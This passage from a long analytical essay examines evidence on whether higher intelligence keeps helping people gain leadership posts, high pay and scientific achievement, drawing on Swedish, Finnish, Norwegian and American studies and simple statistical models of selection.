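The ceiling matters much more for counting people at the extreme. Anywhere from none to all 25 of those men might be above +3 SD. Even all 25 would be only 17% of the group, so step 2 holds for the heads of Sweden's largest companies. Members of parliament have a lower average, and their share in band 9 is probably no higher. But if test scores follow the bell curve, only about 1,700 of the 1.3 million men should be above +3 SD, and the published bands do not show how many of them became leaders. If even a few were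 among the 148 company heads, men above +3 SD would be heavily overrepresented there.

Both studies have cognitive scores only for men, which leaves out a quarter of the mayors and about 42% of the members of parliament. For both sexes, Dal Bó and colleagues also measure education and how much more a person earns than others in the same municipality of similar age, education and line of work. By the earnings measure, women in politics are at least as strongly selected as men, especially in the higher posts. The studies also leave out people who moved to Sweden as adults and anyone born before 1951, who was at least 53 in 2004. Many of the most senior people in business and politics are older than that.

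The test also meas ​ures ability only at age 18. The men took it before university, so higher education didn't affect their scores, but some of them would surely have ranked differently at 45.

These results may also be particular to Sweden. Adams and colleagues doubt that chief executives elsewhere would look very different, because Sweden has about 50% more companies per head on Forbes's list of the world's 2,000 largest than the United States or Britain. That seems reasonable for business, but Swedish politics is harder to generalise from, and Dal Bó and colleagues warn against doing so. In Sweden parties choose the candidates, most councillors do the work in their spare time, and the great majority of individual campaigns for local office spend less than 600 dollars. Systems where candidates must raise millions may reward different people.

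### Guessing American scores from colleges

These studies have no comparable test scores for American leaders, so researchers have used where they went to college as a stand-in. Wai (2013), in *Investigating America's elite*, looked up where 2,254 prominent Americans had studied. He counted someone as probably in the top 1% of ability if they had attended one of 29 highly selective colleges, a top law or business school, or a few equivalents, including some abroad.

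| Group | Number | Attended a school on the list | Attended Harvard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billionaires | 424 | 45.0% | 11.3% |
| Senators | 100 | 41.0% | 12.0% |
| Federal judges | 789 | 40.9% | 11.9% |
| Fortune 500 chief executives | 500 | 38.6% | 13.2% |
| House of Representatives | 441 | 20.6% | 6.6% |

The shares vary a lot by how people made their money. Among billionaires, 69% of those in investments had attended a listed school, compared with 23% of those in food and drink. The figure for chief executives seems stable over time. Marginal Revolution's *How smart are CEOs anyway?* (2015) quotes the abstract of a later study of Fortune 500 chief executives, in which the share was 37.5% to 41% from 1996 to 2014.

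These shares are high compared with elite universities' share of American undergraduates, which The Conversation puts at 2% to 5%. Inferring a person's score from their school is the weak point, and critics cited by Financial Advisor objected that Wai had not looked at individuals' grades. His cut-off for schools was a typical combined score of 1400 on two sections of the SAT, the main college admission test. He relied on the writer Charles Murray for the claim that 1400 is well within the top 1% of all seventeen-year-olds. Murray reasoned that it was in the top 3% of test-takers and that 36% of the age group took the test. But 3% of 36% is about 1.1%, before counting able teenagers who took the rival ACT or no test at all. So 1400 is at the edge of the top 1% at best, and at a college where it is the typical score, about half the students scored lower.

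Wai acknowledges that such schools also admit athletes and the children of alumni with lower scores, and that some very able people study elsewhere for lack of money. He expects the two errors roughly to cancel out. They may not among billionaires and senators, since a prominent family can help with both admission and a later career. He also applied the 2013 rankings to people as old as 97, who reached college age in the early 1930s. He found no significant difference in attendance between the older and younger halves of each group, but that doesn't show that the schools were always equally hard to get into. And a Harvard degree can help a graduate's career whatever their ability, so the degree itself may explain part of the pattern.

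The answer also depends on which schools are counted. Only 11.8% of Fortune 100 chief executives in 2023 had been Ivy League undergraduates, according to a count cited by Who Rules America, a website about power in the United States. Wai, Anderson and colleagues (2024), in *The Most Successful and Influential Americans Come from a Surprisingly Narrow Range*, reported that attendance at 34 of the country's roughly 4,000 institutions sets extraordinary achievers apart from others in their fields. In a survey of 1,810 people, they found that the public tends to underestimate the strength of this link. Education Next's *The Surprising Role of Public Universities in Forging America’s Leaders* replied that graduates of the leading public universities outnumber elite-school alumni in many positions of power, especially in state government.

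Adams and colleagues note that Wai's result poorly matches their own. In Sweden, 17% of large-company heads are in the top 4% of scorers, while Wai puts 39% of Fortune 500 chief executives in the top 1%. If the Americans varied in ability about as much as the Swedish executives do, Wai's figure would imply an average IQ in the low 130s, twice as far above the mean as the Swedish average. Fortune 500 companies are larger on average and may choose from a stronger field, but a gap that wide more likely comes from the method. The Swedish figures deserve more weight because they come from actual test scores, while Wai inferred ability from diplomas.

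Even on Wai's figures, fewer than half of each group had attended a listed school. Some of the rest must have been in the top 1% too, so a majority of each group could still have been at that level. His data don't show how many reached +3 SD, the threshold Barak and Edelman use, because no listed school admits only students at that level.

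## What leaders' average scores can show

Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from above +3 SD if intelligence were the key to leadership, but Swedish leaders average between about +0.4 and +1 SD. This gap is evidence against "a large advantage at every level" only if such an advantage would raise the average close to +3 SD, as step 1 assumes. Hardly anyone is above +3 SD, so the advantage would have to be enormous to raise the average that far.

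### Few people score above +3 SD

Among 100,000 people whose scores follow the bell curve, about 34,000 score between the average and +1 SD, and 135 score above +3 SD. If, for example, one in a thousand of the first group became a leader, and people in the second group were ten times as likely to, the first group would supply 34 leaders and the second one or two.

The people above +3 SD have a tenfold advantage, but the other group is 250 times as large. To supply as many leaders, they would need an advantage of about 250 to 1, and they would still have to compete with nearly 16,000 people between +1 and +3 SD. A group's share of the population before any selection is called its base rate. Because geniuses have such a low base rate, meeting none in a parliament is very little evidence about whether genius helps. A visitor would probably meet none even if it helped a good deal.

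### A steady advantage shifts the whole curve

The example gives everyone above +3 SD the same advantage. A more natural reading of "a large advantage at every level" is that each extra SD multiplies a person's chance of getting a post by the same number. Suppose that number is 2.34 and one in a thousand average scorers becomes a leader.

| Score | People with that score | Chance per 1,000 | Leaders |
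|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 100,000 | 1 | 100 |
| +1 SD | 60,700 | 2.3 | 142 |
| +2 SD | 13,500 | 5.5 | 74 |
| +3 SD | 1,110 | 12.8 | 14 |
| +4 SD | 34 | 30 | 1 |

The chance of becoming a leader grows 2.3-fold with every SD, so someone at +4 SD has thirty times the chance of an average scorer. But the number of people at each score falls by a factor of 1.6 from the average to +1 SD, then by 4.5, 12 and 33 over the next three SDs. The growing chance makes up for only the first of these drops, so most leaders score fairly near the middle.

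The same thing happens for any multiplier, and a few lines of algebra give the exact result. Write the multiplier as exp(*b*), which means 2.718 raised to the power *b*. The chance of a post at score *z* is then proportional to exp(*bz*). The number of people at that score is proportional to exp(−*z*²/2), the formula for the bell curve. Multiplying the two gives the number of leaders at each score:

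exp(−*z*²/2) × exp(*bz*) = exp(*b*²/2) × exp(−(*z* − *b*)²/2)

Expanding the square on the right gives the left-hand side. The factor exp(*b*²/2) is the same at every score, so it doesn't affect the curve's shape. The other factor is a bell curve as wide as the original but centred on *b* instead of zero. Leaders' scores therefore follow the population's curve shifted up by *b* SDs, so their average is *b*. The rule fails for common jobs, because nobody's chance can exceed 100%, but it works well for posts as rare as these.

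This makes it possible to start from an average and work back to the multiplier that would produce it.

| Leaders' average | Multiplier per SD | Chance at +3 SD, compared with an average scorer | Leaders above +3 SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.42 SD (Swedish councillors) | 1.5 | 3.5 times | 0.5% |
| +0.85 SD (heads of firms with 250 or more staff) | 2.3 | 13 times | 1.6% |
| +1.04 SD (heads of Sweden's largest companies) | 2.8 | 23 times | 2.5% |
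| +2 SD | 7.4 | 400 times | 16% |
| +3 SD | 20 | 8,100 times | 50% |

The second row uses the highest average that Barak and Edelman cite for leaders. That average is consistent with a chance of becoming a leader that more than doubles with every SD of intelligence and never levels off. In that case, people above +3 SD would be about twelve times as common among these leaders as in the population but would still hold only one post in sixty.

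The last row shows that for people above +3 SD to fill even half the posts, each SD would have to multiply the chance by twenty, giving someone at +3 SD about 8,100 times the chance of an average scorer. Step 1 is true only if a "large" advantage means something like that. Most people would call thirteen times the chance large, but step 1 is false for an advantage of that size. The Swedish averages rule out a twentyfold multiplier, but they are not evidence against a steady advantage of ordinary size.

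### How a modest correlation gives the same average

A different calculation, based on correlation, gives nearly the same result. Suppose everyone has a success score that combines everything that helps a career, including luck, and the top 1% get the powerful posts. If the scores follow a bell curve, the top 1% average +2.67 SD. If ability correlates with success at 0.3, their average ability is 0.3 × 2.67 = +0.8 SD.

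The 0.3 is invented, but the real figure could be close to it. The 148 men who ran Sweden's largest companies came from about 1.27 million who took the enlistment test, so roughly one man in 8,600 got such a post. On a bell curve, the top one in 8,600 average +3.9 SD. A correlation of just under 0.27 would then produce the 148 men's actual average of +1.04 SD.

This model assumes that ability has constant returns, so each SD of ability adds 0.3 SD to a person's expected success, at the top of the range as much as at the bottom. The chance of reaching the top 1%, however, does not change by a constant amount with each SD.

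| Ability | Chance of reaching the top 1% in success |
|---|---|
| Average | 0.7% |
| +1 SD | 1.7% |
| +2 SD | 3.5% |
| +3 SD | 6.7% |

In percentage points, the gains grow with each step, but as multiples they shrink slightly, from 2.3 to 2.1 to 1.9. A researcher who tracked relative chances could therefore find mildly diminishing returns even if each step of ability were worth exactly as much as the last.

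### Selection on several traits at once

With a correlation of 0.3, ability accounts for 9% of the differences in success (0.3 squared), leaving 91% to everything else. One reader made this the main point of a reply to Barak and Edelman on LessWrong. If anything besides intelligence matters for running a company, the reader argued, selecting for it will lower chief executives' average intelligence. The smartest people are few and not much more likely than others to be charming, perceptive or lucky, so most chief executives will be moderately intelligent, even if more intelligence would have helped every one of them. The reader thought this was true of the real world, not just statistically possible.

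Lewis (2014), in *Why the tails come apart*, had already explained the general pattern. He noticed that the tallest basketball players are not the best, and that the tennis players with the fastest recorded serves were not the best of their time. He guessed that too much of a trait is often a handicap, as when a very tall player loses agility, but he doubted that this explained every case. The best performers fall short of the extreme on almost every trait that anyone checks, and he thought it would be odd if each case had its own hidden trade-off.

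To show that no trade-off is necessary, he imagined a world where wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, and where the two are unrelated. Suppose ten people are at +4 SD in intelligence, 500 are at +3 SD, and anyone with a combined total of at least 5 is very rich. Someone at +4 needs to be at least +1 SD in conscientiousness, and about 16% of people are. Someone at +3 needs to be at least +2 SD, and only 2.3% of people are. A person at +4 is therefore seven times as likely to be very rich, but only one or two of the ten are, compared with about eleven of the 500. Most of the very rich in this world are at +3 in intelligence, even though more intelligence always makes a person richer.

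The same pattern appears on a scatter plot of two correlated traits. The points fill a tilted ellipse with rounded ends, so the point furthest to the right is not also the highest. *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*, a later essay about Lewis's post, illustrates this with a plot of arm strength against grip strength. The two are strongly correlated, but the person with the strongest arm does not have the strongest grip.

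Lewis's post also confuses R-squared with correlation, which makes the effect look stranger than it is. He writes that if one trait explains half the variation in another (an "R-square" of 0.5), people at +4 SD on the first should average only +2 SD on the second. That average is right for a correlation of 0.5, which explains only a quarter of the variation. If ability explained half, the correlation would be about 0.71, and people at +4 SD would average about +2.8 SD.

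In basketball, height does dominate selection. According to Lewis, players in the NBA, the top American league, average about 6 feet 7 inches. American men average roughly 5 feet 9, with an SD of about 3 inches, so the players average a little more than 3 SD above the mean. By the shifted-curve rule, each SD of height multiplies a man's chance of playing in the league by more than twenty. Intelligence has far less effect on who becomes a Swedish politician or chief executive. Yet many thousands of American men are taller than the average NBA player and have never played in the league.

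Selection on several traits also distorts comparisons among the people who succeed. A comment beneath *Why the tails come apart* describes Berkson's paradox, in which two traits that are unrelated or even positively related in the population can be negatively related in a selected group. At a given school, for example, maths and verbal SAT scores may be negatively correlated because the school admits students with similar total scores. If boards choose executives for their combined intelligence and charm, an executive with less of one will usually have more of the other.

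The stereotype of the charming but unremarkable executive could therefore be accurate even if boards prize intelligence. Comparing cleverer executives with less clever ones is also likely to understate what intelligence contributes, since the cleverer ones will tend to be weaker in other ways. This might partly explain why the Swedish companies run by higher scorers had slightly lower operating returns.

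### Barak's rejoinder

Some readers of Barak and Edelman's essay argued that the most intelligent people don't dominate because there are so few of them. Barak gave a good reply when he asked why society doesn't choose its chief executives from those few today. Top posts are also rare, and the Fortune 100 has only a hundred chief executives. In principle, they could be the country's hundred highest scorers on intelligence tests.

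Sweden had enough very high scorers to run its largest companies. If the 148 highest scorers among the 1.27 million men had run the 148 largest companies, the lowest of them would have been at about +3.7 SD. Base rates explain why a moderate advantage produces a moderate average, but Barak can reasonably ask why the advantage is only moderate. The ability that the test measures is not the main factor in who runs Swedish companies.

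Barak and Edelman see little evidence that a talent for leadership is as measurable as a talent for chess, mathematics or athletics, or that it carries over as well from one setting to another. They give the example of Steve Jobs, who did far better at Apple than at NeXT, the computer company he ran between his two periods at Apple. If a leader's success depends that much on circumstances, no personal trait will predict it strongly, whether intelligence, charm or persistence.

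But the rejoinder is about how large the advantage is, and doesn't address step 3, which is about how the advantage changes as intelligence increases. Edelman later agreed with a critic that the point about chief executives might be the weakest in the essay, and added that good evidence on how intelligence affects long-term planning is very hard to find.

### Different curves with the same average

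A steady multiplier fits the Swedish averages, but so do many other rules. If each SD multiplied the chance of a post by 2.6 up to +2 SD, and intelligence beyond that did not raise the chance, leaders would still average +0.85 SD.

| | Chance multiplies by 2.3 per SD throughout | Chance multiplies by 2.6 per SD, then stays flat above +2 SD |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders' average | +0.85 SD | +0.85 SD |
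| Leaders in band 9 (above +1.75 SD) | 18% | 17% |
| Leaders above +2 SD | 12.5% | 10% |
| Leaders above +3 SD | 1.6% | 0.6% |
| Chance at +3 SD, compared with an average scorer | 13 times | 6.6 times |

Extra intelligence helps without limit in the first world, but stops helping at an IQ of 130 in the second. A curve that grew steeper at the top could also produce the same average, because so few people score that high. So the average is not evidence for or against step 3.

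To tell the two rules apart, researchers would need the full distribution of scores from a large number of leaders, on a test that still separates people above +3 SD. Among 1,000 leaders, the first rule predicts 16 above +3 SD and the second predicts 6. Among 148, the first predicts two or three and the second predicts one, and chance could easily reverse that order.

Dal Bó and colleagues published histograms of the whole distributions for politicians. A statistical test found a significant difference between the distributions of every pair of groups, but the last bar for cognitive scores includes everyone in band 9. The two invented rules differ by only about one percentage point in that bar.

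For chief executives, Adams and colleagues also give the share of each group in band 9, which allows a better check. If each additional SD multiplied a man's chance by the same factor, that share could be calculated from the group's average.

| Company's total assets, in kronor | Expected in band 9 with a constant multiplier | Actual share in band 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 100 million | about 10% | 6.6% |
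| 100 million to 1 billion | about 16% | 10.6% |
| 1 billion to 10 billion | about 20% | 13.2% |
| Over 10 billion | about 25% | 16.9% |

In every group, the actual share is about two-thirds of the expected one. The largest companies had only 25 heads in band 9, so luck might explain their shortfall, but the smallest companies had nearly 22,000 heads and show the same pattern. There were also fewer heads than expected at the low end. A constant multiplier would put around a dozen of the 148 large-company heads below band 5, but only one scored that low.

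So the real distribution is narrower than the shifted curve. An extra SD seems to multiply a man's chance of running a company by less at high scores than at low ones. Since so few heads of the largest companies were in band 9, many must have been in bands 7 and 8 to make their average as high as it was, and the chance may rise little between band 8 and band 9. The correlation model also predicts some slowing, but much less, because it would put about 24% of the large-company heads in band 9.

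This is evidence for diminishing returns, at least in a man's relative chance of getting the job, and better evidence than the averages people usually quote. But it doesn't compare men who wanted the same job. A top scorer who becomes a surgeon lowers band 9's share of company heads, however well he would have run a company. The same calculation for Swedish doctors predicts that about 30% are in band 9, and the actual share is 28%.

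## Whether rewards level off at high ability

Fewer heads of Swedish companies are in band 9 than a constant multiplier predicts, which may indicate diminishing returns in one line of work. Several researchers have measured more directly how rewards change with ability, mostly using pay, because tax records cover nearly everyone. Some report that ability levels off among top earners, while others report that the relation gets steeper there. They disagree partly because their data differ, but readers have added to the confusion by treating two questions as one.

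### Two curves from the same people

A researcher can group people by pay and compare the groups' ability, or group them by ability and compare the groups' pay. Step 3 is about the second comparison, because it shows what a person gains from being more intelligent. Leaders' test scores belong to the first, since the people tested were selected for already holding the posts.

The two curves can have different shapes. For example, most people in a town might have ordinary jobs that pay 30,000 a year, while some have professions that pay 60,000 and a few get 500,000 because a firm they joined early happened to succeed.

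| Test score | People | Paid 30,000 | Paid 60,000 | Paid 500,000 | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 10,000 | 8,900 | 1,000 | 100 | 37,700 |
| +1 SD | 2,000 | 1,170 | 800 | 30 | 49,050 |
| +2 SD | 200 | 36 | 160 | 4 | 63,400 |
| Average score at that pay | | +0.12 SD | +0.57 SD | +0.28 SD | |

Average pay rises by 11,350 for the first standard deviation (SD) of ability above the mean and by 14,350 for the second. Each rise is about 30%, so the returns to ability are steady in percentage terms and increasing in money. Yet the people with the largest incomes score lower, on average, than professionals. Someone at +2 SD is eight times as likely as an average scorer to have a profession but only twice as likely to have a windfall, and average scorers outnumber the +2 SD group fifty to one.

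Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu simulated this effect in 2012, as Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* explains. They gave simulated agents different levels of skill and put them through repeated trials. When each trial depended only on skill, successes rose with skill. Then they made early successes increase the chance of later ones, as when a first good job leads to a second. With enough of this feedback, the agents with the most successes were less skilled, on average, than those with somewhat fewer. The most skilled agents were rare and had little room to improve, while many moderately skilled agents got lucky early and overtook them.

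But luck, family or something else flattens the curve only if it matters more for the largest incomes than for middling ones. Even with a steady correlation of only 0.3, average ability climbs in a straight line as success rises. A plateau among top earners is therefore good evidence about how people come by very high pay, and weaker evidence that extra ability stops raising earnings. It is still some evidence because, as the blogger persistentruminator points out in *IQ & Income*, if scores above 115 increased earnings a great deal, we would expect them to raise the average score of high earners.

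### A plateau in Sweden

Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, expected to find a plateau. They reasoned that family connections help most in getting the best-paid jobs and that an early lucky break leads to further success, so ability should distinguish people less and less near the top.

The study started with 670,203 men who entered the Swedish labour market between 1991 and 2003, according to a passage of the paper reproduced on a lawyer's blog, Wash Park Prophet (2023). It kept 59,387 Swedish-born men who had taken the enlistment test at 18 or 19 and whose work could be followed for eleven years centred on age 40.

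Men with higher wages had higher test scores across most of the range, but above about 60,000 euros a year the average score levelled off near one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. In a release from Linköping University (2023), Keuschnigg noted that the top 1% earned twice as much as the average man in the top 2–3%. Occupational prestige showed a similar but weaker plateau. Differences in prestige among accountants, doctors, judges and members of parliament did not follow their test scores.

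The researchers concluded that, in terms of cognitive ability, men with extraordinary wages were no more deserving than men who earned half as much. In a release from the University of Amsterdam (2023), they suggested luck and social background as likely explanations. They did not claim that a given man would earn no more if he were cleverer, and their curve does not show whether he would.

The top 1% of this sample is only about 590 men, but their average score should be accurate to within about 0.1 SD. That is precise enough to show that scores stopped climbing, though the small dip is less certain.

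### No plateau in Finland or Norway

Three weeks after the Swedish paper appeared online, the economist Marko Terviö circulated a Finnish version of the analysis, *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (2023), which he labelled a first draft and "very preliminary". He matched men's scores on the Finnish military's conscript tests to their average earnings between the ages of 35 and 45. The three tests had 40 questions each and covered visual puzzles, words and arithmetic. His strictest sample included only men with a test score and all eleven years of earnings, and had 336,000 men.

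The Finnish and Swedish curves look almost the same below the top tenth of earners, with scores barely changing across the poorest 40% and then rising. In Finland, scores keep rising up to the highest earners, and 29% of the top 1% are in the highest stanine. In Sweden, the share in the highest stanine is flat from the 90th to the 97th percentile of earnings and then falls steeply. Finnish scores rose for years while the military kept the stanine cutoffs fixed, so the highest stanine came to include men outside the top 4% of the population.

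Terviö describes the relation as steeper near the top, but some of that steepness comes from his use of percentiles for earnings. On a bell curve, moving from the 98th percentile to the 99th is a far bigger step in SDs than moving from the 50th to the 51st. Even a steady relation will therefore curve upwards when plotted against percentiles. The table compares Terviö's averages with those a constant correlation of 0.42 would produce. That correlation matches his result for the top 1%.

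| Place in the earnings distribution | Average test percentile in Finland | Expected from a correlation of 0.42 |
|---|---|---|
| 80th percentile | 60 | 60 |
| 90th percentile | 68 | 65 |
| Top 1% | 80 | 80 |

The upper part of the Finnish curve roughly fits a pattern in which each extra SD of earnings goes with the same extra ability, so increasing returns aren't needed to explain it. But the curve contradicts a plateau, which would leave the top 1% near the 90th percentile's average of 68.

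Terviö also plotted the second curve, which step 3 depends on, and found that average earnings rise with test scores at every level. When he measured earnings by rank, they rose in nearly a straight line between the 15th and 90th percentiles of ability and slightly more steeply above that. The steepening was more visible in euros, because top incomes are so spread out. Of the yearly wages earned by men in the top 1% on the test, 11% were in the top 1% for the whole country.

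The Finnish wage file replaces every wage in the top 1% with the median of that group, so Terviö's draft cannot show what happens among the highest-paid one in a thousand. He thinks the replacement would make the relation between ability and wages look flatter than it is, so it probably doesn't explain why he found no plateau.

### Why Sweden might differ

Terviö considered several explanations for the gap and found none convincing. The two studies cover partly different birth years, and the Swedish test has four parts while the Finnish test has three, but neither difference seems likely to affect only the top tenth of earners.

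The definition of earnings is a better candidate explanation. A man who owns a company can often choose whether to take money out as wages or dividends, and the Swedish study counted only wages. *The different returns to cognitive ability in the labor and capital markets* (Bastani, Karlsson and Waldenström, 2023) used enlistment scores for about 1.2 million Swedish men and found that one more SD of ability went with about 20% more labour earnings. The paper reports a figure of 60% for capital income, although its coefficient of 0.56 on the logarithm implies about 75%. If the cleverest rich Swedes receive much of their income as dividends, wage records will rank them too low. Terviö's check gives this idea little support, because leaving out Finnish entrepreneurs' business income barely changed his results. But the check is inconclusive, because neither his study nor the Swedish wage study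 included dividends.

Terviö also wondered whether future top earners had tried less hard on the Swedish test, which would make their scores noisier and weaken the relation between scores and earnings. Swedes took the test before military service, whether or not they went on to serve. Finns took it in their first weeks as soldiers, so those who never served have no scores. But more than 85% of Finland's top tenth of earners had test results, so the missing men would have to be very unusual to hide a plateau. Finally, Terviö suggested that the two economies really do reward ability differently at the top, but he could think of no mechanism that would explain this.

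A well-paid industry that does not select much for ability could be part of such a mechanism. Böhm, Metzger and Strömberg (2018), in *Since You're So Rich, You Must*, found that wages in Swedish finance rose sharply while the talent of its workers did not improve, either on average or at the top. Such pay would flatten the curve if enough of the top 1% work in finance, but it would explain the difference between Sweden and Finland only if it were more common in Sweden.

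The blogger persistentruminator proposes that the Swedish plateau is limited to the early part of a career. In the Swedish paper's breakdown, top earners' scores are roughly flat at ten years of experience and seem to rise again by twenty. The proposal may be right about how careers develop, but it cannot explain why the two studies' main results differ, because both averaged pay over the years around age 40.

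Terviö's draft led to a full study with Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg, covering more than 350,000 men in each of Finland and Norway. Its abstract, which Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024) reprints, reports very similar curves in both countries, steepest at the upper end. The top 1% of earners score about 1 SD higher than median earners, who score about 0.5 SD higher than the bottom 1%. Some high scorers earn very little, but hardly any of the lowest scorers reach the top. The study passed peer review at the journal that had published the Swedish paper, and Terviö and Bratsberg (2024) posted a replication package in *tervio/steeper-at-the-top*.

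Data on more than 700,000 men in two countries are better evidence about pay in general than data on 59,000 men in Sweden, so a plateau looks like the exception, though it may still be real in Sweden. Top earners in all three countries average roughly +1 SD in ability, much like the heads of Sweden's largest companies. Marginal Revolution's author took the new study as support for his view that top performers in virtually any field are extremely smart, but an average of +1 SD is well below that level.

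### The IQ 120 threshold

Long before these studies, psychologists debated whether intelligence stops helping above some score. Warne (2025), in *Is Very High Intelligence More Beneficial than Moderately High Intelligence?*, traces the best-known version of this idea, a threshold at IQ 120, to Dean Simonton in 1976 and Malcolm Gladwell in 2008. David Feldman put the threshold at 150 in 1984. An IQ of 120 is about 1.33 SD above the mean, so a threshold there would mean that more intelligence doesn't help people in the top 9%.

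A statistical illusion may have made the idea that rewards level off seem more plausible. Suppose test scores correlate with success at 0.4, and each extra point helps equally at every level. Among people above IQ 120, the correlation would still fall to about 0.17, because their scores vary less and other differences account for a larger share of the variation in their success. A professor who taught only bright students could reasonably conclude that intelligence mattered little among them, even though another 15 points would help each student as much as anyone else.

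*Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?* (Brown, Wai and Chabris, 2021) is the broadest test. Brown and colleagues used four long-running studies that had followed 48,558 people in the United States and Britain from youth, the earliest beginning in 1957. For many outcomes in education, work, health and social life, they tested whether a curve described the relationship with intelligence better than a straight line. The straight line explained between 0.2% and 25.6% of the variation on average, depending on the outcome. The curve explained only 0.1 percentage points more on average, and most of the larger bends did not reappear in other groups or later surveys. They found no threshold above which higher scores stopped helping, and no sign that higher scores did harm.

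That 0.001 gain in R² is stronger evidence against a plateau at IQ 120 than against one at 130. With a correlation of 0.4, a complete plateau starting at 120 would increase R² by up to about 0.005, several times the gain found. One starting at 130 would increase it by less than 0.001, because so few people score above 130. An average gain of 0.001 therefore doesn't rule out the possibility that additional intelligence has no benefit above 130, and researchers who want to test this have to study people in that range.

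Other results also fit a roughly straight line over the ordinary range of ability. Gladstone and Barrett (2023), in *Understanding the functional form of the relationship between childhood cognitive ability*, compared 5,858 Britons' test scores at age 10 with their finances in middle age. Most measures moved in one direction as ability rose, but debt tended to be highest in the middle of the range. They also cite a meta-analysis in which only 5–6% of studies of job performance found a curved relation, roughly the share expected by chance at the usual 5% significance level. The research group Clearer Thinking compared people with low, average and high IQs and found mostly negligible differences in how strongly IQ correlated with other measures, except for a score for being a good employee.

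### Discovery above the top 1%

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, an American project that began in the 1970s, looked at people far above any of these thresholds. Its researchers gave 13-year-olds the SAT, a test meant for students finishing high school. Very few children score near the maximum at that age, so the test can separate a child who is one in a hundred from one who is one in ten thousand, while both would fall in band 9 on the enlistment tests.

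Even among children in roughly the top 1%, scores on a short test at 13 predicted achievement decades later. Researchers divided these children into four groups by mathematical score and followed them into adulthood. According to *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (2014), the highest group, which had scored at the level of the top 0.01%, did much better than the lowest at earning an advanced degree, publishing scientific or literary work, getting tenure at a research university and obtaining patents.

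Even within the top 1% of ability, people with higher scores are more likely to earn doctorates. Warne's article for RIOT IQ, where he is chief scientist, reports that over half of people at about IQ 156 (the top 0.01%) earned one, compared with 30% of those at IQ 139 (about one person in 200). It also cites a 2014 study by Jonathan Wai, in which the brightest quarter of teenagers in the top 1% earned doctorates at 1.52 times the rate of the least bright quarter. Assuming a bell curve, those two quarters are only about 0.7 SD apart, a fairly small difference in ability. RIOT IQ sells intelligence tests and has an interest in high scores mattering, but these numbers come from academic studies.

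In *The IQ threshold hypothesis*, Stewart-Williams compares the precocious-youth results with the supposed threshold at an IQ of 120 and concludes that the idea is "well known and well loved" but appears to be false. That seems right for academic and scientific achievement. The evidence is weaker on whether each step up in ability adds less than the one before, because the chance of a doctorate can't go above 100%, so its multiplier has to shrink eventually. The study also doesn't isolate intelligence. A child who scores very high in mathematics at 13 probably enjoys it, which would also lead to doctorates and patents, and talent searches connect these children with teachers and special courses.

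Philippe Aghion, Ufuk Akcigit and colleagues matched Finnish conscripts' test scores to patent filings, which provides evidence that does not depend on a talent search. Terviö reports that the share of men who became inventors rose steadily with their scores, from under 1% below the median to about 7% among men with the highest score on the visual puzzles. Terviö calls this another relation that is steeper at the top. That is true in percentage points, but each additional SD may multiply the chance of becoming an inventor by about the same amount. If the highest scorers averaged around +2 SD, a chance that doubled with every SD would produce roughly the sevenfold difference between these groups.

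Science seems to select more strongly for high test scores than politics or business does. *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* reports that a sample of eminent scientists, which included the physicists Luis Alvarez and Julian Schwinger, scored far above even other research scientists. Step 2 of the argument from who holds power would have looked much less secure if the argument had started from eminent physicists instead of mayors.

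### Pay, discovery and command

Pay probably does not level off at high ability, at least within the range that the Nordic tests can measure. Each step up in ability may even add more money than the last. A plateau that began at 3 SD above the mean would hardly show in the Nordic results.

The evidence against diminishing returns is strongest for discovery, because the precocious-youth study is the only one of these studies that includes people in the top 0.01%. Discovery is also where a few people can matter most, because everyone can use what they find.

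Power over people and resources is harder to assess, because no study of this kind follows would-be leaders up to such high scores. The shortage of Swedish chief executives in band 9 suggests diminishing returns in getting the job, but chief executives' pay keeps rising with ability through that band. Very high scorers may therefore become chief executives less often but do well in the job.

Ownership gives people command over resources without a board having to appoint them, and its link with intelligence is fairly strong. Bastani and colleagues found that the link remained when they compared brothers, although the coefficient for capital income fell from 0.58 to 0.34. Men with higher scores also earned better returns on their shares, by about 0.8 percentage points a year for each SD. These estimates fit a single slope to the whole range of scores, so they can't show whether the advantage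 shrinks at the top. But the difference in returns compounds, so over twenty years 100,000 kronor would grow to about 1.72 million at 15.3% a year (roughly the average return on shares in the three years they studied) and to about 1.98 million at 16.1%.

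## Why very able people often do not hold power

The shortage of top scorers among Swedish chief executives has several possible explanations. The brightest people may prefer other work, or lack other traits that the job requires. Followers may dislike leaders who are much cleverer than they are, or power may depend mostly on office, money and luck. Only some of these would mean that intelligence has diminishing returns.

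### Preferring other work

Samuli Knüpfer, an economist who worked on the Swedish study of chief executives, has suggested that many of the smartest people don't want to run a company. He thinks the pay may not make up for the pressure and uncertainty (Science Norway, *The people who become CEOs aren’t necessarily the smartest in the company*).

If he is right, counting leaders is a poor way to measure what intelligence can do. Suppose 6% of people at +1 SD seek a powerful position and 1% of those seekers get one, so that 6 in every 10,000 people at that score end up in power. If people at +3 SD were three times as likely to succeed but only a third as likely to try, the figure would again be 6 in 10,000. Someone who counted only the leaders would conclude that the two extra SDs of intelligence gave no advantage.

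Very able people often go into other careers. Swedish doctors outscore the heads of the largest companies, and more than half of the mathematically gifted Americans at about IQ 156 earned doctorates. The same may have been true in the past. *Abstracts 1-199*, the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton's list of his own papers, reports a 1976 study of historical geniuses in which the creators were more intelligent than the leaders. The intelligence scores in that study are rough. *Intellectual Brilliance and Presidential Performance* (Simonton, 2018) explains that the psychologist Catharine Cox estimated them from records of how early 301 eminent people developed. Biographers may have looked harder for early brilliance in a future philosopher than in a future general.

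Knüpfer is more sceptical about choice as an explanation in his own paper with Adams and others. About 18,000 men in Swedish corporate management had a combination of traits at least as good as that of the median large-company head, more than a hundred for each of the 148 top posts. Adams and colleagues argue that preferences could explain why so few of these managers got the top job only if a large share of them disliked it.

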